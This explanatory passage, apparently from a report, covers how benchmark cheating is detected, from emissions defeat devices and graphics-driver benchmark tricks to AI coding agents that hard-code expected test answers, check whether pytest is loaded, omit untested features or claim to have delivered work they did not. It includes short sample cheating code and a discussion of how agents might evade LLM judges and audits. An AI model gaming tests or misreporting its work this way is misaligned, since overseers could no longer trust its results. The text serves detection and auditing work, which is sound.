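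Contag and colleagues describe an older case that shows why the purpose of such code can be hard to judge. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to burn a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised emissions above the limit, and tests at the time ran with the air conditioning off. The company had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars, even though it was trying to solve a real engineering problem. US law defines a defeat device mainly by what it does to emissions in normal driving, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting the engine.

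Names in code are an unreliable guide to its purpose. Samsung's "BenchmarkBooster" had a descriptive name, but Bosch's documents called Volkswagen's test detection the "acoustic condition". Someone searching those documents for words like "test" or "emissions" could easily have missed it.

Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded that testing cars on rollers "is just not enough anymore", according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. Felix Domke, also on the team, later examined the software of dozens of engine controllers. In their talk *10 years of Dieselgate*, Domke and Burger reported that courts ruled most of the suspicious logic Domke found to be a defeat device.

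### Searching an agent's code

Both searches have a close equivalent for code written by an agent. CurveDiff compared numbers stored in the firmware with published test data. A tester can do the same with an agent's literals, which are values written directly into the code. This short program collects every number in the parcel function's file and prints those that are also expected answers in the six tests:

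```python
import ast
tree = ast.parse(open("parcel.py").read())
numbers = {n.value for n in ast.walk(tree)
           if isinstance(n, ast.Constant)
           and isinstance(n.value, (int, float))}
print(numbers & {5.5, 7, 11.5, 19, 34, 49})
```

The program prints all six answers for version A, which stores them in a table, and none for the correct function or versions B and C. The tester should also compare the literals with the tests' inputs, because a function can single out the tested weights without containing any of the answers. That comparison produces more accidental matches. For example, the correct function contains 10 and 30 as the surcharge and its threshold, and both numbers are also tested weights.

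Long or unusual values are therefore better evidence than short, common ones, but even they can have another explanation. In *EvilGenie*, one agent wrote a program that contained several expected answers with up to 17 digits. The program first calculated each result properly, then used the stored values to decide how many decimal places to print, because the tests required an arbitrary number of places that differed for each answer. *EvilGenie* did not count this as reward hacking. It is still special-casing, since the program formats the tested values differently from others, but it doesn't hide an inability to solve the problem.

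An agent can also avoid a match by writing 11.5 as 23/2, or by reading the answers from the test file when the program runs. The tester should therefore search for the names of test files too.

Looking for environment sniffing is the equivalent of reading the text inside Samsung's system app. On most computers, one command is enough for a first look:

```
grep -nE "pytest|unittest|sys.modules|environ|inspect" parcel.py
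```

This finds the line in version B that checks whether pytest is loaded. It also flags a lot of legitimate code, because programs routinely read environment variables to choose a database or display language. It misses a program that assembles the word from "py" and "test", or one that uses something like Fiat's timer. A function that computes its results properly for its first thousand calls and then returns a guess that takes little computation would pass most test suites without any reference to tests in its code.

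Reachability analysis looks for code that the program never uses. Tehrani and colleagues applied it to the GPU kernels that their model wrote. Their checker lists all the custom kernels in the code, then starts from the part that the harness calls and collects every name used there. If a name belongs to another function or class in the file, the checker also collects the names used in that function or class, and it continues until it finds no new ones. If it reaches none of the kernels, the submission earns no reward.

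This catches a kernel that the model defined and never called. It doesn't catch one that the program calls only under a condition that is never true:

```python
if self._ext is None:        # always true
    return old_method(data)
else:
    return new_kernel(data)
```

The checker counts `new_kernel` as reachable because its name appears in the code. It also counts a kernel as reachable if the program runs it but discards the result. Tehrani and colleagues therefore passed the remaining submissions to a language model that looked for such tricks.

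A tester can also find the unused branch by running the program and recording which lines execute, as Yao and colleagues had their auditing agent do. In version B of the parcel function, the line `return 20` never runs during a test, which should make a reader suspicious. But the line that adds the surcharge in the correct function never runs either, because none of the six parcels weighs more than 30 kg. The tester therefore has to read the lines that didn't run and judge whether they belong there.

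### Language models as judges

These searches can't distinguish a legitimate table of prices from a table of test answers. A person could, but reading every program takes too long, so researchers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to read the code and assess whether it is an honest solution.

*EvilGenie*, first published in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, compared LLM judges with two other detectors. Its researchers took 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each one, an agent had ten minutes and a folder with the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the program that ran them. It could read and edit all four files. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten, as hidden tests.

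The main comparison used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers separated nine "ambiguous" problems, whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's rules, from the other 145. Clear reward hacking was rare on those 145. Codex hard-coded test cases in 0.7% of its solutions and Claude in 2.1%, while Gemini changed the test program in 0.7%. On the nine ambiguous problems, each agent hard-coded answers in two to four cases.

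Claude also wrote what the researchers call heuristic solutions for 20.7% of the unambiguous problems. A heuristic solution might solve small inputs properly but return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. The researchers classed this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

They then compared the detectors with their own review of the flagged solutions:

- **Hidden tests.** Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacking, three were heuristic and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the hidden tests. Some of its hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible with hidden results didn't single them out.
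- **Edits to the test files.** Only Gemini changed or deleted these files. It usually deleted the test program after passing, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct every time.
- **LLM judges.** The judge received only the problem and the finished code. On unambiguous problems GPT-5 missed no known case and wrongly flagged one honest solution, because the code contained an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. On ambiguous problems GPT-5 made four, nearly all of them debatable.

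*EvilGenie* concludes that the judges were highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little, but the evidence for this is limited. The comparison of judges covered 308 solutions but only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, too few to rank the better models reliably. The researchers also reviewed few of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so a shortcut that every detector missed would not count as an error for any of them. The hidden tests came from the same imperfect collection as the visible ones, and better tests might have caught more. Hidden tests also usually cost less than a judge, and an agent can't influence them by writing persuasive comments in its code.

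### Why larger projects are harder to judge

A contest solution is well suited to review by a judge because it usually fits on a page or two, does one job, and comes with a precise description of that job. A change to a real project may involve dozens of files, and the judge may need to know the rest of the project to see what is wrong.

The available figures suggest that judges are less accurate on longer or more complex tasks. *EvilGenie* compares its results with those from tests of GPT-5 on such tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both judges missed 16.7% of reward hacking, but METR's wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with 1% in *EvilGenie*. In *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH*, judges also did much worse on bugs from real projects than on contest problems.

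Faults in larger projects are also less likely to look like tricks. Zhao and colleagues described a faulty database in which a judge reading any one file would find nothing dishonest, but hidden tests exposed the fault. Hidden tests may therefore be more useful than judges for large programs, although *EvilGenie* found the reverse for small ones.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 records of conversations between a user and a coding agent, which averaged about 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the records, and three software engineers checked them. Just over half contained at least one of 54 kinds of reward hacking.

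The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read each record alone and 63% when it compared several at once. These are macro F1 scores, which reflect missed cases and false alarms for both the honest and the dishonest records, although Deshpande and colleagues call them detection rates. Tossing a coin for each record would score about 50%, so 45% is very poor and 63% is not much better than guessing.

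Comparing records probably helps because it shows the judge what ordinary work looks like, and the judges did better when more of the records in a group contained no hacks. The judges had more trouble with hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than with hacks visible in the code's form, whereas people did well on both. The records were artificial, and Deshpande and colleagues had asked for hard-to-spot hacks, so judges may do better on the shortcuts that agents usually take.

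Results from November 2026 are much better. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four judges on 1,577 coding samples. The judges caught between 67% and 87% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 11.1% of the honest samples. They had a description of how the grader worked and a list of ways to manipulate it, which an auditor of an unfamiliar project may not have.

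### Why half of a good judge's flags can be wrong

Even when a judge's error rates are low, about half of its alarms can be false. Suppose a company has 1,000 patches (changes to existing code), and 5% of them contain a shortcut. Its judge catches 90% of the patches with shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Patches | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shortcut | 50 | 45 | 5 |
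| Honest | 950 | 47.5 | 902.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92.5 | 907.5 |

Only 45 of the 92.5 flags are right, or 49%. Honest patches are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the others. In general, if p is the share of patches with a shortcut, r the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of honest patches that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

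The judges in the November 2026 study show how much depends on p. The published accuracy figures imply that about 37% of the samples contained reward hacking. The last two columns below apply the formula to each judge's error rates:

| Judge | Shortcuts caught | Honest code wrongly flagged | Flags right in the study | Flags right if p were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 91% | 49% |
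| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% | 81% | 29% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 92% | 50% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 90% | 46% |

The researchers had set each judge's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of honest code in a separate set of samples. DeepSeek's rate turned out to be more than twice that, so an error rate measured on one set of programs may not hold for a company's own.

In a more realistic case, METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. If its judge's error rates apply to those runs, the judge caught 15 of the 18 and wrongly flagged about 35 others, so only about 30% of its flags were correct.

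At the other extreme, *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its two judges classed 57% of the runs as reward hacking. With a base rate that high, 96% of the example judge's flags would be correct. Average rates for individual agents ranged from 21% to 76%, so even within one benchmark a flag is more likely to be correct for some agents than for others.

False alarms also distort the overall rate. In the example, the judge flags 9.3% of the patches, nearly twice the true 5%. If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for this. When the judge flags a share q of all patches, the true share is

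p = (q − f) / (r − f),

which here gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.05. This corrects the total, but it doesn't reveal which flags were wrong.

Checking each flag again can reduce false alarms. A second judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes would confirm about 40 of the 45 correct flags and only 2 or 3 of the wrong ones, so 94% of the remaining flags would be right. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, as happened with the two that Zhang and colleagues used to read GPU kernels.

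A different kind of check is therefore more useful than another opinion. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, first uses simple rules to pick out suspicious runs and then has a judge examine them. The judge's instructions include the warning "Most candidates are false positives" and tell it to discard those. This gives the judge a realistic base rate but may also lead it to dismiss some real shortcuts. A failed witness test is stronger evidence than the judge's verdict.

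The accuracy the company needs depends on how it uses the flags. If a person reads all 92 or so flagged patches, the judge has cut the reading by more than 90% and missed only five shortcuts. If the company automatically rejects every flagged patch, it discards more honest work than dishonest work.

### Disabling a part

A tester can check whether a piece of code matters by disabling it and rerunning the tests. Ma and colleagues did this with their agents' data-table libraries, which the tests could reach only through the demonstration page. They looked at four functions (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) in the 12 runs where the agent had access to the tests, 48 cases in all.

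A script first scanned the code and counted the places where the demonstration page called the library. In eight cases the library had no working version of the function. In twelve it had one, but the page never used it and did the work itself.

To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced the unused methods with empty ones that did nothing. The scores stayed the same in all twelve cases. As a control, they did the same in three cases where the page did use the library, and the scores fell:

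| Function | Does the page use the library? | Tests passed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, GPT-5.5 | No | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Resizing, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Keyboard, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Keyboard, GPT-5.5 | Yes | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

Both runs in the resizing rows had passed all 222 tests, so their scores didn't reveal that only one of the two libraries was in use. In its final message, the GPT-5.5 agent listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among the things it had built, and a judge who looked for the files would have found them.

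The controls are essential because a score can also stay unchanged when the tests don't exercise the disabled part. For example, if a tester disables the surcharge in the correct parcel function, all six tests still pass. Ma and colleagues could rule this out for resizing and keyboard navigation, because the same tests failed when they disabled a library that was in use. They ran no such control for sorting or selecting rows, and relied instead on finding no call to the library in the code.

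An unused method may also work perfectly well. The experiment shows only that passing the tests is no evidence that it does.

A tester can also disable a suspected trigger. In version B, this means replacing the check for pytest with `False`:

```python
def price(kg):
    if False:        # was: "pytest" in sys.modules
        return 4 + 1.5 * kg + (10 if kg > 30 else 0)
    return 20
```

With the check disabled, all six tests now fail, which shows that the correct prices depended on pytest being present. If the check had only selected a trial database with the same contents, disabling it would have left the prices unchanged. Disabling the check is a useful alternative to running the function outside pytest when a large project can't run without its test program.

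Disabling parts of the code is less informative for version A. If the tester deletes the entry for 5 kg, the function returns 0 for that weight and the other five tests still pass. A genuine price list would behave the same way. The table is suspicious because the company asked for a formula.

### What reading leaves undecided about version C

The searches give these results for the parcel functions:

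| Check | Correct function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answers in the code | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Tested weights in the code | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Signs of environment sniffing | None | None | pytest | None |
| Lines that the tests never run | The surcharge | None | `return 20` | None |

Versions A and B each stand out in at least one row. Version C looks cleaner than the correct function, which contains two of the tested weights and a line that the tests never run. All of these searches look for suspicious code, so they miss version C, which is wrong because something is missing.

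A person or an LLM judge comparing the code with the company's instructions should notice the missing surcharge. The omission shows that the function is wrong, but not whether the agent left the surcharge out by mistake or on purpose.

The record of the agent's work may show whether the omission was deliberate. If the agent wrote that the tests stop at 30 kg and that it could therefore skip the surcharge, the omission was deliberate. If the surcharge doesn't appear in the record, either explanation is possible.

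Ma and colleagues had full records of their agents' actions and still could not tell whether the agents were dishonest or incompetent. Some agents wrote about matching what the tests checked, which suggests they knew they were building for the tests. But some also finished by describing a complete library they had not delivered, which suggests they hadn't noticed the difference.

The company can learn more by giving the agent the job again with and without the tests, as Ma and colleagues did. If the agent usually includes the surcharge without the tests and omits it with them, the tests are probably causing the omission. If it omits the surcharge equally often either way, carelessness is more likely. Neither result would prove why the original program omitted the surcharge.

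## Independent audits and private versions of the test

Every method described so far needs someone with a reason to investigate and access to the right materials. In the hardware cases, that person seldom worked for the organisation that published the benchmark.

### Who found the shortcuts

| Case | Who noticed first | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Quake III, 2001 | Press (HardOCP) | A renamed copy |
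| 3DMark03, 2003 | Press and other members of Futuremark's beta programme | The developer build |
| 3DMark Vantage, 2009 | Rival company (AMD) | Unknown, but the press confirmed it with a renamed copy |
| SunSpider, 2010 | Engineer at a rival (Mozilla) | Edited copies |
| Galaxy S4, 2013 | Forum user | The chip's clock speed, after which AnandTech searched the phone's software |
| Geekbench 3 on Samsung and Sony devices, 2013–14 | Benchmark maker | A database of results |
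| Huawei phones, 2018 | Press (AnandTech) | A disguised copy from a benchmark's developer |
| xalancbmk, 2024 | Standards body (SPEC) | Unknown |
| REDMAGIC 11 Pro, 2026 | YouTuber (Saityo) | A disguised copy |

Someone other than the benchmark's publisher was the first to notice seven of these nine cases. Rivals have skilled engineers, but they also have a strong motive to complain, so their accusations need checking. In the Vantage case, anyone could check the accusation by renaming a file.

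Other discoveries depended on help from the publisher. Reviewers needed the developer build to see Nvidia's clipping planes. The news site Firstpost ran about 300 tests on various phones, using public copies of AnTuTu and Geekbench and private copies supplied by the apps' creators, according to PhoneArena's *300 tests later, these phone makers were found to indeed cheat*. Some phones became almost too hot to hold when they ran the public copies.

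Publishers relied on the press in turn. AnandTech told UL about Huawei's phones two weeks before UL delisted them, according to *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks* (Frumusanu, 2018). UL tested three models itself and accepted AnandTech's results for a fourth, the P20.

The table is a biased sample because it contains only the special-casing that somebody found. Many of these products recognised a program by its name, which is the easiest trigger for outsiders to remove.

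### 3DMark03 after the audit

When Futuremark published its audit of Nvidia's drivers on 23 May 2003, it also released build 330 of the benchmark, which those drivers did not recognise. Futuremark's evidence was strong, but its position was awkward because hardware makers helped to fund 3DMark by joining the beta programme, and Nvidia had recently left. According to GameSpot's *Nvidia accused of cheating in 3DMark 03*, an Nvidia representative said that membership cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that Futuremark seemed to have set out to make Nvidia's products look bad. Futuremark denied taking revenge.

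Ten days after the audit, Futuremark withdrew its accusation but did not retract its evidence. In a joint statement with Nvidia, reproduced in TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003), it called the driver's design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". It said that each graphics chip now had its own best way of running a program, as processors did. Futuremark's PCMark2002 already contained separate versions of its processor test for AMD and Intel.

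That argument might justify replacing a shader with one that suits Nvidia's chip, but it can't justify the clipping planes, which left out part of the sky. The statement retracted none of the eight detections. Futuremark also repeated that 3DMark03 forbade changes to its workload, and said this rule had obliged it to release the new build.

The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) suggested that Futuremark could not afford to antagonise Nvidia. In the forum thread *nVidia vs Futuremark Continued*, a member of the website Beyond3D who posted as "Reverend" recalled reading a draft of the audit, foreseeing legal danger, and advising Futuremark to describe what the drivers did without using the word "cheat". Another participant asserted that Nvidia had threatened to sue, but offered no evidence. Money and fear of a lawsuit are both plausible reasons for Futuremark's retreat.

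In August, Futuremark (2003) announced that Nvidia had rejoined the programme. There is no sign that money changed the audit's findings, and Futuremark had also reported ATI's smaller offence. But an auditor that takes fees from the companies it audits will face suspicion whatever it does. Futuremark's accusation looked vengeful because Nvidia had stopped paying, and its later reconciliation with Nvidia made it look weak.

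Build 330 had a separate weakness, which was that Nvidia could download it and study the changes. Weinand, in *NVIDIA Detonator FX 45.23*, compared a later driver with the one that Futuremark had audited. Both ran the patched benchmark on a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra:

| Test | Driver 44.03 | Driver 45.23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 4,729 | 5,715 | +21% |
| Game test 1 | 160.1 | 169.7 | +6% |
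| Game test 2 | 37.6 | 42.5 | +13% |
| Game test 3 | 30.5 | 33.9 | +11% |
| Game test 4 | 19.1 | 33.9 | +77% |
| Pixel shader test | 19.4 | 47.7 | +146% |
| Fill rate, single texture | 1,479.9 | 1,479.6 | 0% |

The new score almost matched the 5,806 that Futuremark had measured before the patch. The gains were largest in game test 4, where the audit had found three of the eight detections, and in the pixel shader test, where preventing detection had more than halved the speed. Weinand concluded that the optimisations were active again.

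These scores alone can't rule out that a new driver also contains real improvements. But TechSpot's *More ATI NVIDIA optimizations* reported that another driver from the same period, 44.6x, recognised all of the shader changes in build 330. The card still ran much slower when a script called NVAntiDetector blocked this detection.

In September, Futuremark published its stricter guidelines, which banned detection of 3DMark. It had spent months discussing them with the main hardware makers, so the companies it audited had a say in the rules.

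In November, Futuremark (2003) released another build, 340, and began counting only scores from drivers it had tested and approved. This was a better defence than another patch alone, because scores from a new driver had previously counted until someone found a cheat in it.

The policy soon came into use with Nvidia's next driver. The driver's release notes listed "Re-enabled NVIDIA's compiler technology for 3DMark03 Patch 340 performance", according to Legit Reviews' *nVidia and FutureMark's 3DMark03*. Nvidia called this compiler technology, but the note tied it to one build of one benchmark. Futuremark had not approved the driver, so scores obtained with it did not enter the official statistics.

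### A version that manufacturers never receive

UL, which took over 3DMark, keeps a private version of the app that it gives to neither the public nor manufacturers. If a phone scores much higher on the public version than on the private one, UL can prove, without revealing the private version's name, that the phone gives the public version special treatment.

As a penalty, UL Solutions delists the phone, moving it to the bottom of its rankings and showing no score for it. Delisting covers every result for that model, including those from honest owners. The manufacturer can appeal or release an update that complies with the rules. Samsung's Galaxy S4 and Note 3, for example, need Android 4.4.2 or later for a valid score.

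UL also avoids the argument over the word "cheat". Its rules apply whatever the manufacturer intended, so it only has to show that the phone treated the benchmark differently. In REDMAGIC's case, a PhoneArena reviewer who had used the phone for more than six months thought the scores were partly justified if demanding games trigger the same fast mode. UL can reject the score without deciding whether that is right.

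The 2018 dispute with Huawei also produced a joint statement, but it ended on firmer terms than the dispute with Nvidia. UL (2018) issued the statement one day after delisting the phones, called the delisting temporary and promised to work with Huawei on future benchmarks. But UL still objected to a performance mode that turned on by default when a benchmark ran, and would restore the scores only after Huawei gave all users access to the mode.

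A private version can catch a phone that recognises the graphics commands only if UL also alters the contents, as Futuremark did. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because they don't have the app. However, in both the Huawei and REDMAGIC cases, someone outside UL had already found a similar gap with another disguised copy.

Secrecy also does not make an auditor financially independent. UL still accepts sponsors for 3DMark. The power-supply maker Seasonic became a sponsor in July 2026, according to the news list on Futuremark's old website, which UL now runs.

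SPEC marks results but leaves them public, as it did with Intel's xalancbmk scores. This preserves evidence, and ServeTheHome could compare Intel's compilers because the old scores were still available. However, a note added years later comes too late to help people who have already bought the server. Under the rules of its graphics group, SPEC can also ask a company to remove an optimisation that recognises a benchmark, or make it more general, and resubmit the results.

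### Auditors who check before publication

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which computer and database companies founded in 1988, requires an audit before a company publishes a score. It adopted this system after a dispute in April 1993, when the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of adding an option called "discrete transactions" to its database solely to raise its scores on the TPC-A benchmark (Shanley, 1998, *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*).

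According to Tech Monitor's account of Standish's report, the option bypassed many of the features that protect data from errors and kept only those that TPC-A needed. Auditors had already checked the disputed results, but an audit can enforce only existing rules. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and Shanley thought it had a point because the rules did not mention such options.

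The TPC never decided whether Oracle had broken the spirit of its rules. It added a new one, Clause 0.2, which took effect for TPC-A in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all of its results. The clause prohibits "benchmark specials", which improve benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing. The version in the TPC-C benchmark, which simulates a company's order processing, lists signs of a special in the form of questions (TPC (2010)). They include:

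- Has the vendor documented the feature, and does it support it?
- Does it exploit some limited aspect of the benchmark that real users' work would not share?
- Does the vendor discourage customers from using it?
- Do customers in that market actually use it, or is there evidence that they will?

A feature can be judged a special without failing every question. The TPC requires a "clear preponderance" of the evidence rather than certainty, which is a sensible standard where the motive is hard to prove.

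In late 1993 the TPC also created a group of certified auditors who have to approve every result before publication. Under Clause 9.1.1, an auditor may gain nothing from the outcome except fees for the audit. The auditor also can't belong to the submitting company or to a supplier of any component, and can't have been its paid performance consultant on that benchmark. This is stricter than Futuremark's arrangement, but if companies can choose among auditors, one with a reputation for being tough may lose work.

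The checklist includes a check for special-casing. In TPC-C, about 1% of new orders contain an item number that doesn't exist, and the database has to cancel them. A program written to expect these orders could take a shortcut. The auditor therefore checks that they make up between 0.9% and 1.1% of new orders, and that the program relies on their occurrence only in permitted ways.

The auditor's letter of approval and a full description of the system are public. Rivals can challenge the result before a technical board, and the Council's members vote on it. Shanley reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, on running TPC benchmarks. They can afford this because they publish few results, but nobody would pay that much to check one patch from an agent.

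### Who should hold the tests for an agent's code

With an agent, the tests need to be kept from both the agent, which could read or alter them while it works, and the company that develops it, which could train it on them.

Hiding the test file until the agent finishes isn't enough, because grading usually means running the agent's code. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, report that BenchJack, an automated auditor, reached nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving their tasks. Their own framework, Split-Bench, runs the code in one place and judges the results in another. For the parcel function, the separation might look like this:

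```python
# Test machine: has the agent's code but no answers
from parcel import price
for kg in (12, 31, 40):
    print(kg, float(price(kg)))

# Grader: has these answers but never runs the agent's code
answers = {12: 22, 31: 60.5, 40: 74}
```

Code that takes over the test machine can print any number, but only the correct prices will pass. This requirement also defeats the `Price` class.

Separation protects the answers but doesn't improve the choice of tests. These three weights expose versions A, B and C, but A and C would still pass if the test used only the original six. The agent's code could also still tamper with a timer on the test machine, so a speed test needs a clock that the code can't reach.

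An agent still needs feedback while it works. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives it a scorer it can read and, in some tasks, edit. A separate evaluator in an isolated container then recalculates the result on data the agent can't reach. The company could do the same by giving the agent its six tests and keeping the heavier parcels for the final check.

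The record of the agent's work also needs protection from the agent. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that SWE-bench runs its tests on the project folder the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. It instead checks the agent against a record that the agent can't edit.

An outside auditor can run a private app on a Samsung phone without sending it to Samsung, but testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the task there. The auditor can withhold the hidden tests and answers, but not the instructions. If the developer might have retained the instructions, the auditor should assume that the developer can train later models on similar tasks.

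Scores leak information too. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, and their scores on the hidden test vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points above the average, and the developer can publish that one. An auditor can prevent this by limiting submissions or by retesting the chosen version on new tasks.

Some companies have put the answers into the agent. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* says that OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, contained encrypted solutions to the benchmark's tasks. Terminal-Bench removed the agent, and OpenBlock apologised. In this case the agent contained the special-casing, much like a graphics driver with stored shaders. Terminal-Bench checks for some faults automatically but also relies on outsiders to detect cheating after publication, as graphics benchmarks did.

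### Outside audits in 2026

Several recent audits of coding benchmarks, including Yao and colleagues' TestJack, come from people who did not develop the models in question. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used a coding agent to look for defects in 34,285 benchmark tasks. *OWE-Bench* (2026) had language models read every run by the agents on its leaderboard, then checked each exploit they reported by hand.

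Some outside auditors, such as Cursor, sell competing models, so others should repeat their tests, as the press did after AMD's complaint about Intel.

Developers also audit themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Poolside, says that all four agentic benchmarks it used were open to cheating, through leaked project history or web searches. Poolside removed the history and offered its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It also searched its runs with a language model and human reviewers, and found no significant reward hacking. Outsiders can inspect the fixes, but unless Poolside releases the runs, they have to trust its reading of them.

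An LLM judge can have a conflict of interest as well, since it may favour work by its own model. *TensorBench* (2026) deals with this much as the TPC deals with auditors. GPT-5.5 makes the final decision on code from the Claude Opus 4.7 agent, and Claude does so for the GPT-5.5 agent. For the other five agents, the two judges must agree, and disagreements go to further review. *TensorBench* also compares the judges' rate of agreement on each related agent's work with their rate on the rest, and flags a difference of five percentage points or more.

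### When to replace tests and what to publish

Tests need replacing once an agent or its developer could have learned the answers, and repairing when they are wrong. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means no change). The old version therefore ranked the agents fairly well, but its scores were a poor measure of how many tasks each could do.

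*Every benchmark is broken* proposes releasing small corrections within days, so that agents need rerunning only on the tasks that changed. This is a good way to fix errors, but leaked answers require new tasks. To check for leaks, the auditor can keep some old tasks and add unseen ones of similar difficulty. If newer agents improve much more on the old tasks than on the unseen ones, the old tasks have probably lost their value. No fixed interval for replacing tasks suits every benchmark, since Nvidia's drivers recognised a new build of 3DMark03 within months.

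Publishing the evidence conflicts with keeping tests secret. *OWE-Bench* makes its findings unusually easy to check. It lists every deliberate exploit attempt it found, with the run's score, and 11 borderline cases that it did not count. It counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose. The agent's stated reasoning can support the case but isn't necessary, because models differ widely in how much of it they reveal. Attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed still count.

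*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* similarly gives the task and the lines of code behind each finding, so others can dispute it. The researchers themselves checked only a sample of the findings. They acknowledge that reasonable auditors will disagree about how serious some defects are, and show how rankings change under different exclusion rules instead of publishing a single corrected ranking.

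An auditor can keep its tests secret during an audit and still let others check them later. It can publish a checksum of the test files before it starts, and the files themselves when it retires them. Anyone can then confirm that the auditor did not change the tests to suit a result, and can examine whether they were fair. While the tests are secret, the auditor can publish the scores, the rules, the number of submissions and the kinds of shortcut it found.

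### Auditing an agent instead of a patch

Every copy of a driver has the same trigger, so Saityo needed to test only one phone to expose a whole phone model. An agent writes a different program each time, and its shortcuts vary. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating* reports evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 programs written by Grok 4.5. In some cases, the agent had found the finished feature elsewhere in the project and copied it. An auditor who checked only one of the 30 programs at random would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing no evidence of cheating.

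An audit of an agent therefore has to estimate a rate. If the auditor checks 60 random patches and finds shortcuts in three, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. The estimate depends on how many shortcuts the auditor can recognise. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript review tool found, and warned that the tool might have missed others.

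Rerunning an agent costs much less than preparing a TPC result, so the auditor can collect a large sample and compare runs with and without signs of a test. But repeated runs also give shortcuts more chances to pass a check. Suppose a check catches 90% of shortcuts, and an agent that always takes one keeps trying until the check accepts its patch. The chance that a shortcut passes within ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

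Rejecting a patch is also a weak penalty. Huawei's reputation suffered when UL delisted its phones, but no company's reputation depends on a single patch. The customer should therefore count rejected attempts as well as accepted ones, and an outside auditor should publish the rejection rate for each version of the agent. A developer may then train its model on the auditor's findings to lower that rate, which can teach the model to conceal its shortcuts instead of avoiding them. The auditor should keep some of its detection methods private for this reason, as UL does with its renamed app.
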